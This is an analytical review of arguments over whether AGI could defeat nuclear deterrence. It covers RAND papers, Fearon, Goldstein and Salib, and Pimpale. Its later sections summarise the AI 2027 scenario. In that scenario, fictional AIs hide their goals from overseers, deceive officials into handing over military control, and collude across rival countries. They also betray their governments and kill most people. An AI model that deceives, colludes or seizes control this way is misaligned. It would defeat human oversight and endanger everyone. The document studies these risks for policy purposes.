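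Mitre gave no probability for any of the five problems. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its timing uncertain. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk he gave that June, in which he said that a wonder weapon could take many forms, including a tool that accurately predicted how complex situations would turn out. He added that no such tools existed yet.

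Mitre's example in the Senate was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond with one of its own. He called this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting the nuclear term. But a country whose hackers cannot respond still has its missiles, and Mitre did not say that the weapon would disable them. He warned that it could disrupt the military balance "in key theaters", spread dangerous capabilities and speed up the race. His claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, although both describe a sudden and decisive advantage.

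The second problem on Mitre's list gives a reason to doubt the first, because he told the senators that in past military innovation, adopting a new technology well had mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. If that holds for AGI, the country that gains most might be the one that reorganizes its forces fastest, even if another country invented it. Mitre said widespread AGI could upset several contests, including the one between hiders and finders, but didn't say whether it would favour hiders or finders.

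Mitre still wanted the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", as he put it in a video that accompanied the testimony, and to plan for the possibility that China would get ahead. That is reasonable even if such weapons are unlikely. But plans of this kind depend heavily on what officials believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

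### Two tiers of dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguished two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner had treated as one. They wrote that "subnuclear dominance" would allow a state to subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

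The table lists the technologies that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to each tier and adds what the leader would still need in order to escape retaliation.

| Tier | Technology | What the leader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Subnuclear dominance | A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure | A way to stop nuclear retaliation |
| Subnuclear dominance | Exotic devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | A way to stop nuclear retaliation |
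| Subnuclear dominance | Next-generation drones | A way to stop nuclear retaliation |
| Strategic monopoly | A "transparent ocean" that reveals missile submarines | Weapons close enough to sink them all at about the same time |
| Strategic monopoly | AI that locates every mobile launcher | Weapons that arrive before the launchers move |
| Strategic monopoly | Elaborate deceptions that leave a rival unsure what is happening | A way to destroy its forces while it is confused |
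| Strategic monopoly | Missile defence that stops all retaliation | Protection against bombs that do not arrive by missile |
| Strategic monopoly | Inventions nobody can foresee | Unknown |

Drones are in the lower tier, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to destroy nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues list deception systems, Geist's fog-of-war machines, among the threats to mutual assured destruction. Geist thought these systems would mainly help a country hide its weapons, but a state could also use them to conceal its preparations for a first strike.

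Most of the upper-tier technologies could form part of a disarming attack but would not be enough on their own. The paper does not explain how a state that had found every submarine and launcher would destroy them all before any could fire.

Its wording is appropriately cautious, with "may", "might" or "could" in nearly every sentence about these weapons. It suggests that a state that alone possessed superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", a comparison Aschenbrenner had also used. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute, quotes that line and calls it "certainly possible" that superintelligence would produce a wonder weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems. By then, RAND's phrase "wonder weapon" had come to cover something much closer to Aschenbrenner's claim than Mitre's example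 was.

The executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* is also firmer than the section on weapons. It says that a state that built and controlled a highly capable AI would pose "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which requires only that rivals fear a strategic monopoly. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But American officials already knew what a working bomb could do, whereas a government that attacked a data centre to prevent a strategic monopoly would be relying on a forecast of what the AI could do.

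### What China would expect

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected the arguments for and against three premises behind that conclusion. The premise most relevant to nuclear weapons is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Under this premise, China would expect either the Communist Party to fall or the country to stop being a great power.

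One argument for the premise is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small American lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Another is that a superintelligence might escape American control and take over both countries. That would give China good reason to worry, but it doesn't depend on the United States being able to disarm China. The remaining arguments are about whether China would see the danger. Its spies would probably follow American progress closely, and it would have time to react if the change took months or years. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and stealing a laboratory's plans is easier than predicting how its AI will affect the balance of power.

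Delaney lists only one main argument against the premise, which is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. For example, an attacker might use tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions, but the drones would probably miss some launchers and could leave dozens of warheads working.

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose its power at about 70%. This estimate concerns Chinese beliefs and is little evidence of whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Delaney gives about 60% each to the other two premises, that China would then act to slow American AI and that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.

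Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would make the United States almost certain to get what it wanted from China, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with almost no losses. If some Chinese warheads survived, the United States might have a decisive advantage without an overwhelming one, and its losses from removing China as a rival might outweigh the benefits.

### Fearon's answer to the wonder weapon

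In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published five commissioned papers as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors, who included Mitre and Predd, invited specialists in AI, international relations and national security, and let each use their own definition of AGI. The volume therefore collects arguments, without a common model or new data.

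James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. He considered Mitre and Predd's first two problems, wonder weapons and a shift in global power, too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. His argument covers superintelligence as well as AGI. He wrote that a state could end mutual vulnerability only with a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

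Fearon compared much of the debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argued that if an AI could take over a rival's nuclear command network, the rival could disconnect the network from the outside world. If the AI built a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle bombs in along with illegal drugs. If the AI could detect all smuggling too, Fearon said, "that would really be something". He added that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power.

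He then looked for things that superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between two routes by flipping a coin in private, no enemy can predict the choice, however intelligent it is. But an enemy with enough forces could cover both. Building new weapons also requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Automation might remove many of those people, so this limit is weaker in the robot economy Shulman described than it is today.

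Fearon's argument about testing is more convincing. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. If 1,000 independent steps all have to work and each works 99.9% of the time, the plan succeeds 37% of the time. If each works 99.99% of the time, that rises to 90%. A leader would want to know which figure was right, but being 95% sure that a single step meets the higher standard takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Real plans have backups, so some steps could fail harmlessly. A military can also test missiles and software separately, but it cannot test how the enemy's crews will behave during the strike.

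Like Aschenbrenner, Fearon became more certain as he went on. He began by calling it "not likely" that AGI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons and offered several judgements as guesses, but he concluded that "AGI will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". His argument supports the earlier wording better, because it depends on the rival having well-prepared forces and enough time to change them. Fearon accepted that AGI might weaken today's forces, and that the speed of any response would depend on politics and organization. A rival with only months to respond might not adapt its forces in time.

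Two months later, Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar case in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He pointed out that Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have gone badly wrong if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. AGI might find the best plan available, he argued, but carrying it out would still be a gamble. He found it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike in a world where nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. But Aschenbrenner and Shulman expected superintelligence to change those facts, so Weisiger's argument works only if they are wrong.

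Weisiger also doubted that a nuclear monopoly would be a usable advantage. Nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq. So even a state that had disarmed its rivals might not win everyday disputes, let alone control the world.

### Hiding and finding in later RAND work

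In January 2026, RAND returned to the contest between hiders and finders in a report by Burdette and six colleagues. They examined four competitions in future warfare: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offence versus defence. For each, they considered what would change if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. This is a better way to study superintelligence than starting from a particular weapon, but the report mostly concerns battles between conventional forces.

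The report's treatment of quantity shows why that matters. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 advanced autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, fight 950 cheap drones. The Lanchester square law, a simple model of battles of attrition, measures a force's strength as

fighting strength = quality × number²

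The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The example supports Shulman's view that mass production could be decisive in a conventional war. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country may still be able to destroy its attacker's cities after losing nine-tenths of its nuclear weapons, a proportion of losses that would defeat an air force in battle.

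The RAND team expected the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken in the contest between hiding and finding. An AI system could run decoys, move forces while no satellite was overhead, broadcast fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. ScienceBlog reports that the team thought this could work even against superintelligence, for the reasons Geist gave in his book.

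Fearon agreed, citing the book, and Geist co-wrote the 2026 report. The apparent agreement among several RAND publications therefore comes largely from one line of research. Lin's point about worst cases applies to all of them.

Fearon also passed on a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. Defenders have unusual options, but not all of them are good. Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, too shallow to hide a large submarine well, and a country would probably have to build the boats on the shore. None of this could happen within a lead of a few months.

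The 2026 report also bears on Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, a splendid first cyber strike. Attackers in cyberspace have an advantage today because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code. The RAND team thought AI could reduce that advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws. This would make such a strike harder, at least against countries that had replaced their old code. The team also warned that an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network would have access to the whole network.

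### Preparing for a belief that may be false

Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. In another chapter of the 2025 volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argued that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warned that a state that thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

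Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thought most of the danger would come from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The better information that comes with openness would reassure both sides if nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but if deterrence would fail, the weaker side would learn that it was running out of time.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on the changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. It is meant to make sense whether or not wonder weapons are likely, and it does, provided that countermeasures can keep pace with the weapons.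 *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, argues that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. If so, a strategy like RAND's would help the United States much more than it would help Russia or China, the countries with most reason to fear for their deterrents.

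## 2025: AI strategy writers who expect deterrence to survive

Some writers who expect AGI to transform warfare still doubt that it will defeat nuclear arsenals. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made this case in the Lawfare article that discussed Aschenbrenner's drones. They thought the most important question about the AGI race was whether nuclear deterrence would survive it, not who would win.

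They began by conceding that the first country with AGI might be able to win a conventional war against all the others, and might be tempted to start one before its rivals caught up. They borrowed the description of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and asked readers to imagine the Allies of the Second World War with tens of millions of Oppenheimers.

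### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib argued that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, its first owner will not rule the world, because the United States and Russia could still destroy an attacker. If AGI breaks deterrence, one country could become the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute or annex territory. They thought breaking deterrence would endanger everyone, whoever won, because threatened governments would first take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

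In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), the forum writer owencb warned that if second strikes became infeasible, there might be no peaceful arrangement that every country had an interest in keeping.

Both sides are in danger while the outcome is undecided, but the danger may not last. A government that had finished disarming its rivals would have much less to fear from them, and one that expected to finish quickly might accept the risk. Goldstein and Salib also left out mixed cases, in which deterrence might survive for Russia but not for Pakistan, or protect a country from invasion but not from slow pressure.

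### Simple weapons

Goldstein and Salib doubted that AGI could easily disable nuclear weapons, partly because the weapons are so simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. Churning seawater also helps to hide submarines, because physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through it. Goldstein and Salib thought the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

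Simplicity is a good defence against hacking, but it doesn't protect a missile from drones. The crews also need orders, and Goldstein and Salib accepted that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit them. Their point about seawater applies mainly to sound. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale proposes looking for submarines from space instead, using radar to spot their wakes and lasers to see below the surface, though the lasers need clear weather.

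### How threatened states would adapt

Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that nuclear powers would adapt their forces. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch. An enemy who killed the president could delay retaliation until a successor took over. If AI-controlled drones made assassination easy, the president could give others the authority to launch. This needs no new technology, and President Eisenhower gave some commanders such authority in advance in the 1950s.

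States could also automate retaliation, going further than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. In one version Goldstein and Salib describe, missiles launch automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals to stop them. Killing a country's leaders would then trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

Both measures work against an attack on leaders or communications, but neither would help if the attacker had already destroyed the missiles. The coded message is also a new weakness, because an enemy who learned to forge it could keep the system from firing during an attack.

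Goldstein and Salib's most extreme suggestion was that a weaker state could hide a stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to explode them all at once, which might cause a nuclear winter. No missile shield could prevent this, because the state would not have to deliver the warheads to a target. But nuclear winter depends mainly on smoke from burning cities, and warheads exploding in a desert would start few fires. Governments tested more than 400 megatons of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, mostly in remote places, without causing a nuclear winter.

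Fallout would be a more realistic threat. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers "salted" bombs, which maximize fallout, and regards them as a last resort because they would also endanger the country that built them. Rivals would doubt that a government would use such a weapon unless its own survival were at stake. They could also try to find and sabotage the stockpile, as with any other weapon.

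### What a surviving deterrent does not protect

Even an intact arsenal protects only the things a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expected the first country with AGI to win such wars much more easily and to start more of them. If that country were China, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and it would lose "the power to police the globe".

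This is a large concession because countries such as Japan and Poland have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise has always been less believable than a threat to avenge an attack on American cities, and American conventional forces help make it more believable. If China could easily defeat those forces, an American president might have to choose between abandoning Japan and starting a nuclear war. A country could therefore take away most of its rival's influence abroad without coming close to ruling the world.

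Goldstein and Salib thought that more frequent proxy wars might not greatly increase the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as the leading country did not invade nuclear-armed states. But each war would be another chance for one side to misjudge what the other would tolerate.

### Slow diffusion and the second-strongest AI

Other AI writers expect deterrence to last because they doubt that any country will get far enough ahead in AI to overcome it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known case for slow diffusion, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that its effects will take decades because people and organizations change slowly. On this view, a rival would have years to react to each new weapon.

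In his first post on decisive strategic advantage, Pimpale summarizes the military version of the argument, although he is less sceptical himself. He writes that critics think a new weapon might need a lot of energy and many physical experiments, and might then fail in the field or fit badly into existing forces. They also think the leader's secrets could leak in the meantime.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much the physical work matters. If AI could do a fraction *p* of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would speed up by a factor of

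1 / (1 − *p*)

Suppose a new interceptor takes six years of design and paperwork, then four years of testing and construction. Even an AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. Robots could shorten the testing and construction, which is one reason Shulman's argument depends on them.

Slow adoption would hold back both sides, but the defender already has a working arsenal, so delay generally favours deterrence. The argument is weaker for attacks that need little construction, such as hacking.

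In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on slow AI progress. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, as in the scenario he discusses, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He was writing about defenses against engineered diseases and chemicals, but the same reasoning suggests that a country with the second-best AI could also improve its nuclear forces quickly. The argument is much weaker for a country with no advanced AI of its own.

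### The reply that arsenals only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay written in May 2025 or later, gives the best reply from a writer who also takes superintelligence seriously. It agrees that a first strike alone would probably fail, partly because an attacker might use up many of its warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of sinking the submarines. Missile defence alone would be slow and expensive. The essay estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because most would be over other parts of the world at launch.

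But according to the essay, a first strike combined with missile defence might succeed. The attacker could also avoid a nuclear war by making a series of demands, each too small to justify one, while using AI to persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless.

The essay argues that deterrence survived the Cold War largely because technologies such as missiles improved gradually, giving each side time to protect its forces. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both countries would have been tempted to strike first.

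On this account, nuclear weapons mainly give the defender time. They make the attacker unsure of success, and while it hesitates, the defender can strengthen its second strike, which makes the attacker unsure again. A defender with comparable AI can repeat this until technological change slows down, but one without it falls further behind no matter how long the attacker waits.

The essay therefore expects different results for different countries:

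- The United States probably could not defeat China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could automate its factories and invent new weapons.
- Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with chips and models, its economy and armed forces would eventually become obsolete.
- Smaller nuclear powers would be easier still to overcome. They have fewer warheads, and some depend on a great power for essentials, as North Korea does on China for coal and food.

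The essay cites the collapse of the Soviet Union to show that a country can outgrow a nuclear rival without defeating it in war. This is weak evidence, because Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and still deters the United States with it. A nuclear power in economic decline can lose its allies and much of its territory without its missiles becoming useless. The better argument is that a state decades behind in technology could no longer tell whether its forces were safe, or replace them once they weren't.

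Russia's lag in AI software could also be much shorter than Pimpale assumes. He expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best ones. But in the same post he puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. Russia would still need large numbers of chips to run these models, and it might not trust foreign AI with its weapons.

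A reader of the essay raised Bostrom's point that retaliation might not deter AI systems with backups. The author replied that how large an advantage an attacker needs depends on what it fears losing. A democratic government would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophe. But if machines did all the work, leaders in secure bunkers would have less practical reason to protect their citizens and might take more risks in a crisis.

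### What a state could do without advanced AI

Many adaptations need no AI, at least at first. The times in this table are rough estimates for a state that already has a substantial arsenal.

| Adaptation | Time needed | Need for advanced AI | Risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more submarines at sea and missile trucks away from their bases | Days to months | None | Slightly higher, because a rival may think an attack is coming |
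| Let more people order a launch | Days to months | None | Higher |
| Set up simple decoys and netting | Weeks to months | None, but AI could help them fool better sensors | Little change |
| Launch before incoming missiles land | Already possible for the US and Russia | None | Much higher |
| Automate retaliation | Months to years | None | Much higher |
| Build more warheads and launchers | Years | None, but a rival with better AI may build defences more cheaply | Somewhat higher |
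| Fix software flaws before an enemy's AI finds them | Continuous | Probably essential | Lower |
| Invent new ways to hide or deliver weapons | Years | Essential for keeping up with a much faster rival | Depends on the weapon |

Sending missile submarines and trucks out of their bases looks like the best first step. Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile missiles at known bases, so a surprise attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Dispersing the missiles would remove much of that advantage within days. But it would wear out crews and equipment, and Pimpale thinks satellites could still find most of the trucks.

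Building more weapons would work for longer, but he expects it to become uneconomical. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack. That is a hundredfold reduction, but elsewhere in the article he suggests that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. An interceptor would then cost as much as a missile, and a defender firing four at each missile would spend four times as much as its rival. A much richer country could afford that, so the result would depend on economic growth as well as on cheaper interceptors.

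Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming attack. That is enough time for all the simple measures in the table, but perhaps not for a new class of submarine. A frightened government might prefer automatic retaliation because it seems a quick way to ensure a response even if its leaders are killed.

Protecting deterrence with an automatic launch system could be very dangerous. If the system had a 1% chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of a mistaken launch within 20 years would be about 18%. If two rivals each had such a system, it would be about 33%. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when leaders authorize their use and never work otherwise. Automation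 makes weapons more likely to work when authorized, but also more likely to launch when they shouldn't.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Launching on warning leaves only minutes for such a judgement. A system that launches when a message fails to arrive might leave no one to make that judgement, and a broken communications link could trigger a launch.

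Existing commitments might not prevent this. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. But a timer that fires missiles unless someone resets it doesn't need AI, so a government could build one and still claim to honor the agreement.

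## 2025 and 2026: what happens to nuclear weapons in published AGI scenarios

Goldstein, Salib and Pimpale discussed what threatened governments could do to protect their arsenals. Scenario writers have to decide what those governments actually do, month by month. The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to an intelligence explosion in 2027, then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, and a later AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain rebuilds its AI more safely, and the United States comes to dominate a new world government. Nuclear weapons come up in fewer than a dozen short passages, and nobody fires one.

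### What officials fear in August 2027

By August 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's ten times faster, and DeepCent is two months behind. American defence officials start to take seriously ideas that were hypothetical a year earlier. They wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead might let hackers leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Diplomats wonder whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if deterrence looked likely to fail. They see nuclear arms treaties as a possible model for limiting AI, but the government would rather extend the American lead. It also asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

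These are sensible worries, and Mitre had described similar ones to senators a month before *AI 2027* appeared. But nobody in the story finds out whether they are justified. A two-month lead is also much shorter than the year or more that Aschenbrenner and Shulman usually had in mind. At 25 times the normal speed, two months of AI research would equal about four years of work at the normal pace, but submarine drones and interceptors would still take time to build and test.

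Kokotajlo and colleagues published five supplements, on timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, AI goals and security, but none on the military balance. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers theft, hacking and sabotage between AI projects. It doesn't mention nuclear forces, but some of its figures are relevant to the officials' question about hacking. By December 2027 in the forecast, the American AI succeeds half the time at hacking jobs that would take five experts 200,000 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for the Chinese AI. Dean expects this 50-fold advantage to slow Chinese AI research by only 40%, partly because China has moved the work to a guarded site with no outside network connections.

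Nuclear command systems are probably at least as isolated. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker might need to disable a command system for only an hour. Dean also relied partly on a poll of ten security professionals. Still, the forecast gives some reason to doubt that hacking alone would leave a nuclear power defenceless after so short a lead.

### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly seize power openly, but it considers this too risky. According to a footnote, humans are still ahead in physical capabilities and "things like access to nuclear weapons", and might stop it for good or delay it for a long time. Nuclear weapons therefore help deter Agent-5 from an open takeover, but they also make it more secretive, and it becomes a trusted adviser to most senior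 officials instead.

In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. By then the leading AIs on each side have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Each military hands more control to AI because it fears the other side's weapons, so the plot works whether or not a disarming strike is possible.

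Another footnote lists weapons that Agent-5 might provide. The most direct threat to a second strike is a fleet of underwater drones that would follow enemy missile submarines and attack them all at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this might take a few thousand drones. China has six missile submarines, so 3,000 drones would allow 500 for each. The story's factories could easily build that many, since they make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

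Finding a submarine and keeping up with it is harder. Most of today's underwater drones run on batteries at a few knots, while a nuclear submarine can travel at more than 20 knots for weeks. Drones waiting outside a port could perhaps track a submarine in relay, but the footnote doesn't go into such details. It also doesn't include a weapon for destroying missile trucks that have already left their bases.

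By 2029 both countries have new interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say which would prevail. They expect the robot economy to double in about a year, or somewhat faster while it can trade with the human one. At that rate, a year or so of production might not be enough to build a nearly perfect missile shield.

The AIs then propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to serve everyone but serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills most people with engineered diseases, and drones hunt down the survivors, including sailors on submarines. The submarines survive the first attack, as their designers intended, but the crews have no enemy country to retaliate against because Consensus-1 has factories all over the world, including in the crews' own countries.

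Vitalik Buterin points out that defences against disease would also improve by 2030. If some governments survived as a result and still had working weapons, they could at least bomb data centres. But this ending, like Bostrom's takeover story, gives little indication of whether one country could disarm another.

### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain loses its lead while rebuilding its AI, and by December 2027 the United States and China have AIs of similar ability. But the US government has arranged for OpenBrain to take over most of its American competitors' computing power, giving it half the world's supply. China fears that it will never catch up, and considers going to war unless the Americans agree to slow down. Here Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who had predicted that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. In the story, the two countries hack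 each other's projects, but China doesn't bomb anything.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, compares this kind of situation to an approaching nuclear monopoly. He argues that an America willing to use nuclear weapons would win every conflict with a Russia that had none, so a Russia that saw this coming would have to surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. But during the real American monopoly, the Soviet Union built its own bomb, with help from spies, instead of surrendering or attacking.

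In February 2028, OpenBrain's new AI gives the President three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race, or make a deal. Racing would mean gaining enough of an advantage to crush China militarily or destroy it from within. The AI warns that China, which is already making vague threats, might go to war to prevent this, possibly with nuclear weapons. The President decides to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight or that the two sides can make a deal before a war turns nuclear. At this point American AI speeds up research 200-fold and Chinese AI 150-fold, so the lead is still small.

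That July, China's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI accepts and tells the White House. The two AIs design a joint successor to enforce their bargain. They also design a public peace treaty that gives both governments most of what they want. In 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless coup, assisted by drones, leads to elections, and the government loses power without using any of its hundreds of nuclear warheads.

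### Why nobody retaliates

The two endings contain at least five moments when someone might have used nuclear weapons:

| Moment | Who might use them | What prevents it in the story |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027, slowdown ending | China, because it expects to fall permanently behind | Not explained |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | China, because the US has decided to race | Not explained, though China races too, on similar advice from its own AI |
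| 2029, race ending | Either country, if the arms race leads to war | The AIs negotiate peace |
| 2030, race ending | Surviving submarine crews | They have no enemy country to strike, and drones soon kill them |
| 2030, slowdown ending | The Chinese government, as it loses power | Its AI works against it, and the threat looks like a domestic uprising |

Nuclear retaliation requires a government to know that it is under attack and who is responsible. A government whose most trusted adviser is secretly hostile may know neither until it is too late. This is a real weakness in deterrence and the most useful idea about nuclear weapons in *AI 2027*. It also lets the scenario avoid showing how an AI would find every missile truck or stop every warhead.

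The story is harder to defend at the first two moments, when China knows who its rival is, has working weapons and fears that time is running out. Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman all thought these conditions would give a country reason to attack data centres. Chinese leaders might still wait, since a nuclear war would be worse for them than almost any treaty. But the peaceful outcome depends on their waiting, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't argue that they would.

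The account of the coup also has a gap, because it does not show what China's missile officers do. Under the treaty, both countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only the joint AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that once most chips are new, attacking the other country would mean winning a civil war first. That could be true of robots and drones that depend on data centres, but it is less clear for older missiles, which people can launch without advanced AI. The coup depends on the missile officers being confused, loyal to the protesters or without orders, and showing one of them would make it easier to believe. China stores most of its warheads away from the missiles, which would help the plotters because few officers could act alone.

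Russia has hardly any part in the slowdown ending, despite its huge nuclear arsenal. It hints at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues never mention it by name again. They write only that other countries have similar uprisings and that conflicts tend to end in America's favour. But Russia has no leading AI of its own that could betray it, so its government could not fall the way China's does unless Russia had come to rely on someone else's AI.

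### Later and rival stories

In July 2026 the same team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Such a deal could protect nuclear deterrence by keeping either country from gaining a large and sudden lead.

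It would not stop rapid industrial growth, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts at roughly a doubling every year in this scenario. If two countries started with equal output, and one doubled its output every 12 months and the other every 18, the first would grow 64-fold in six years and the second 16-fold. The faster one's output would then be four times as large, which probably wouldn't be enough to overcome a rival that kept improving its arsenal.

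A secret project would be more dangerous because the rival would get no warning. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader worried that researchers might discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which rules for giant data centres would not cover. Others pointed out that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that restricting what researchers can publish would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

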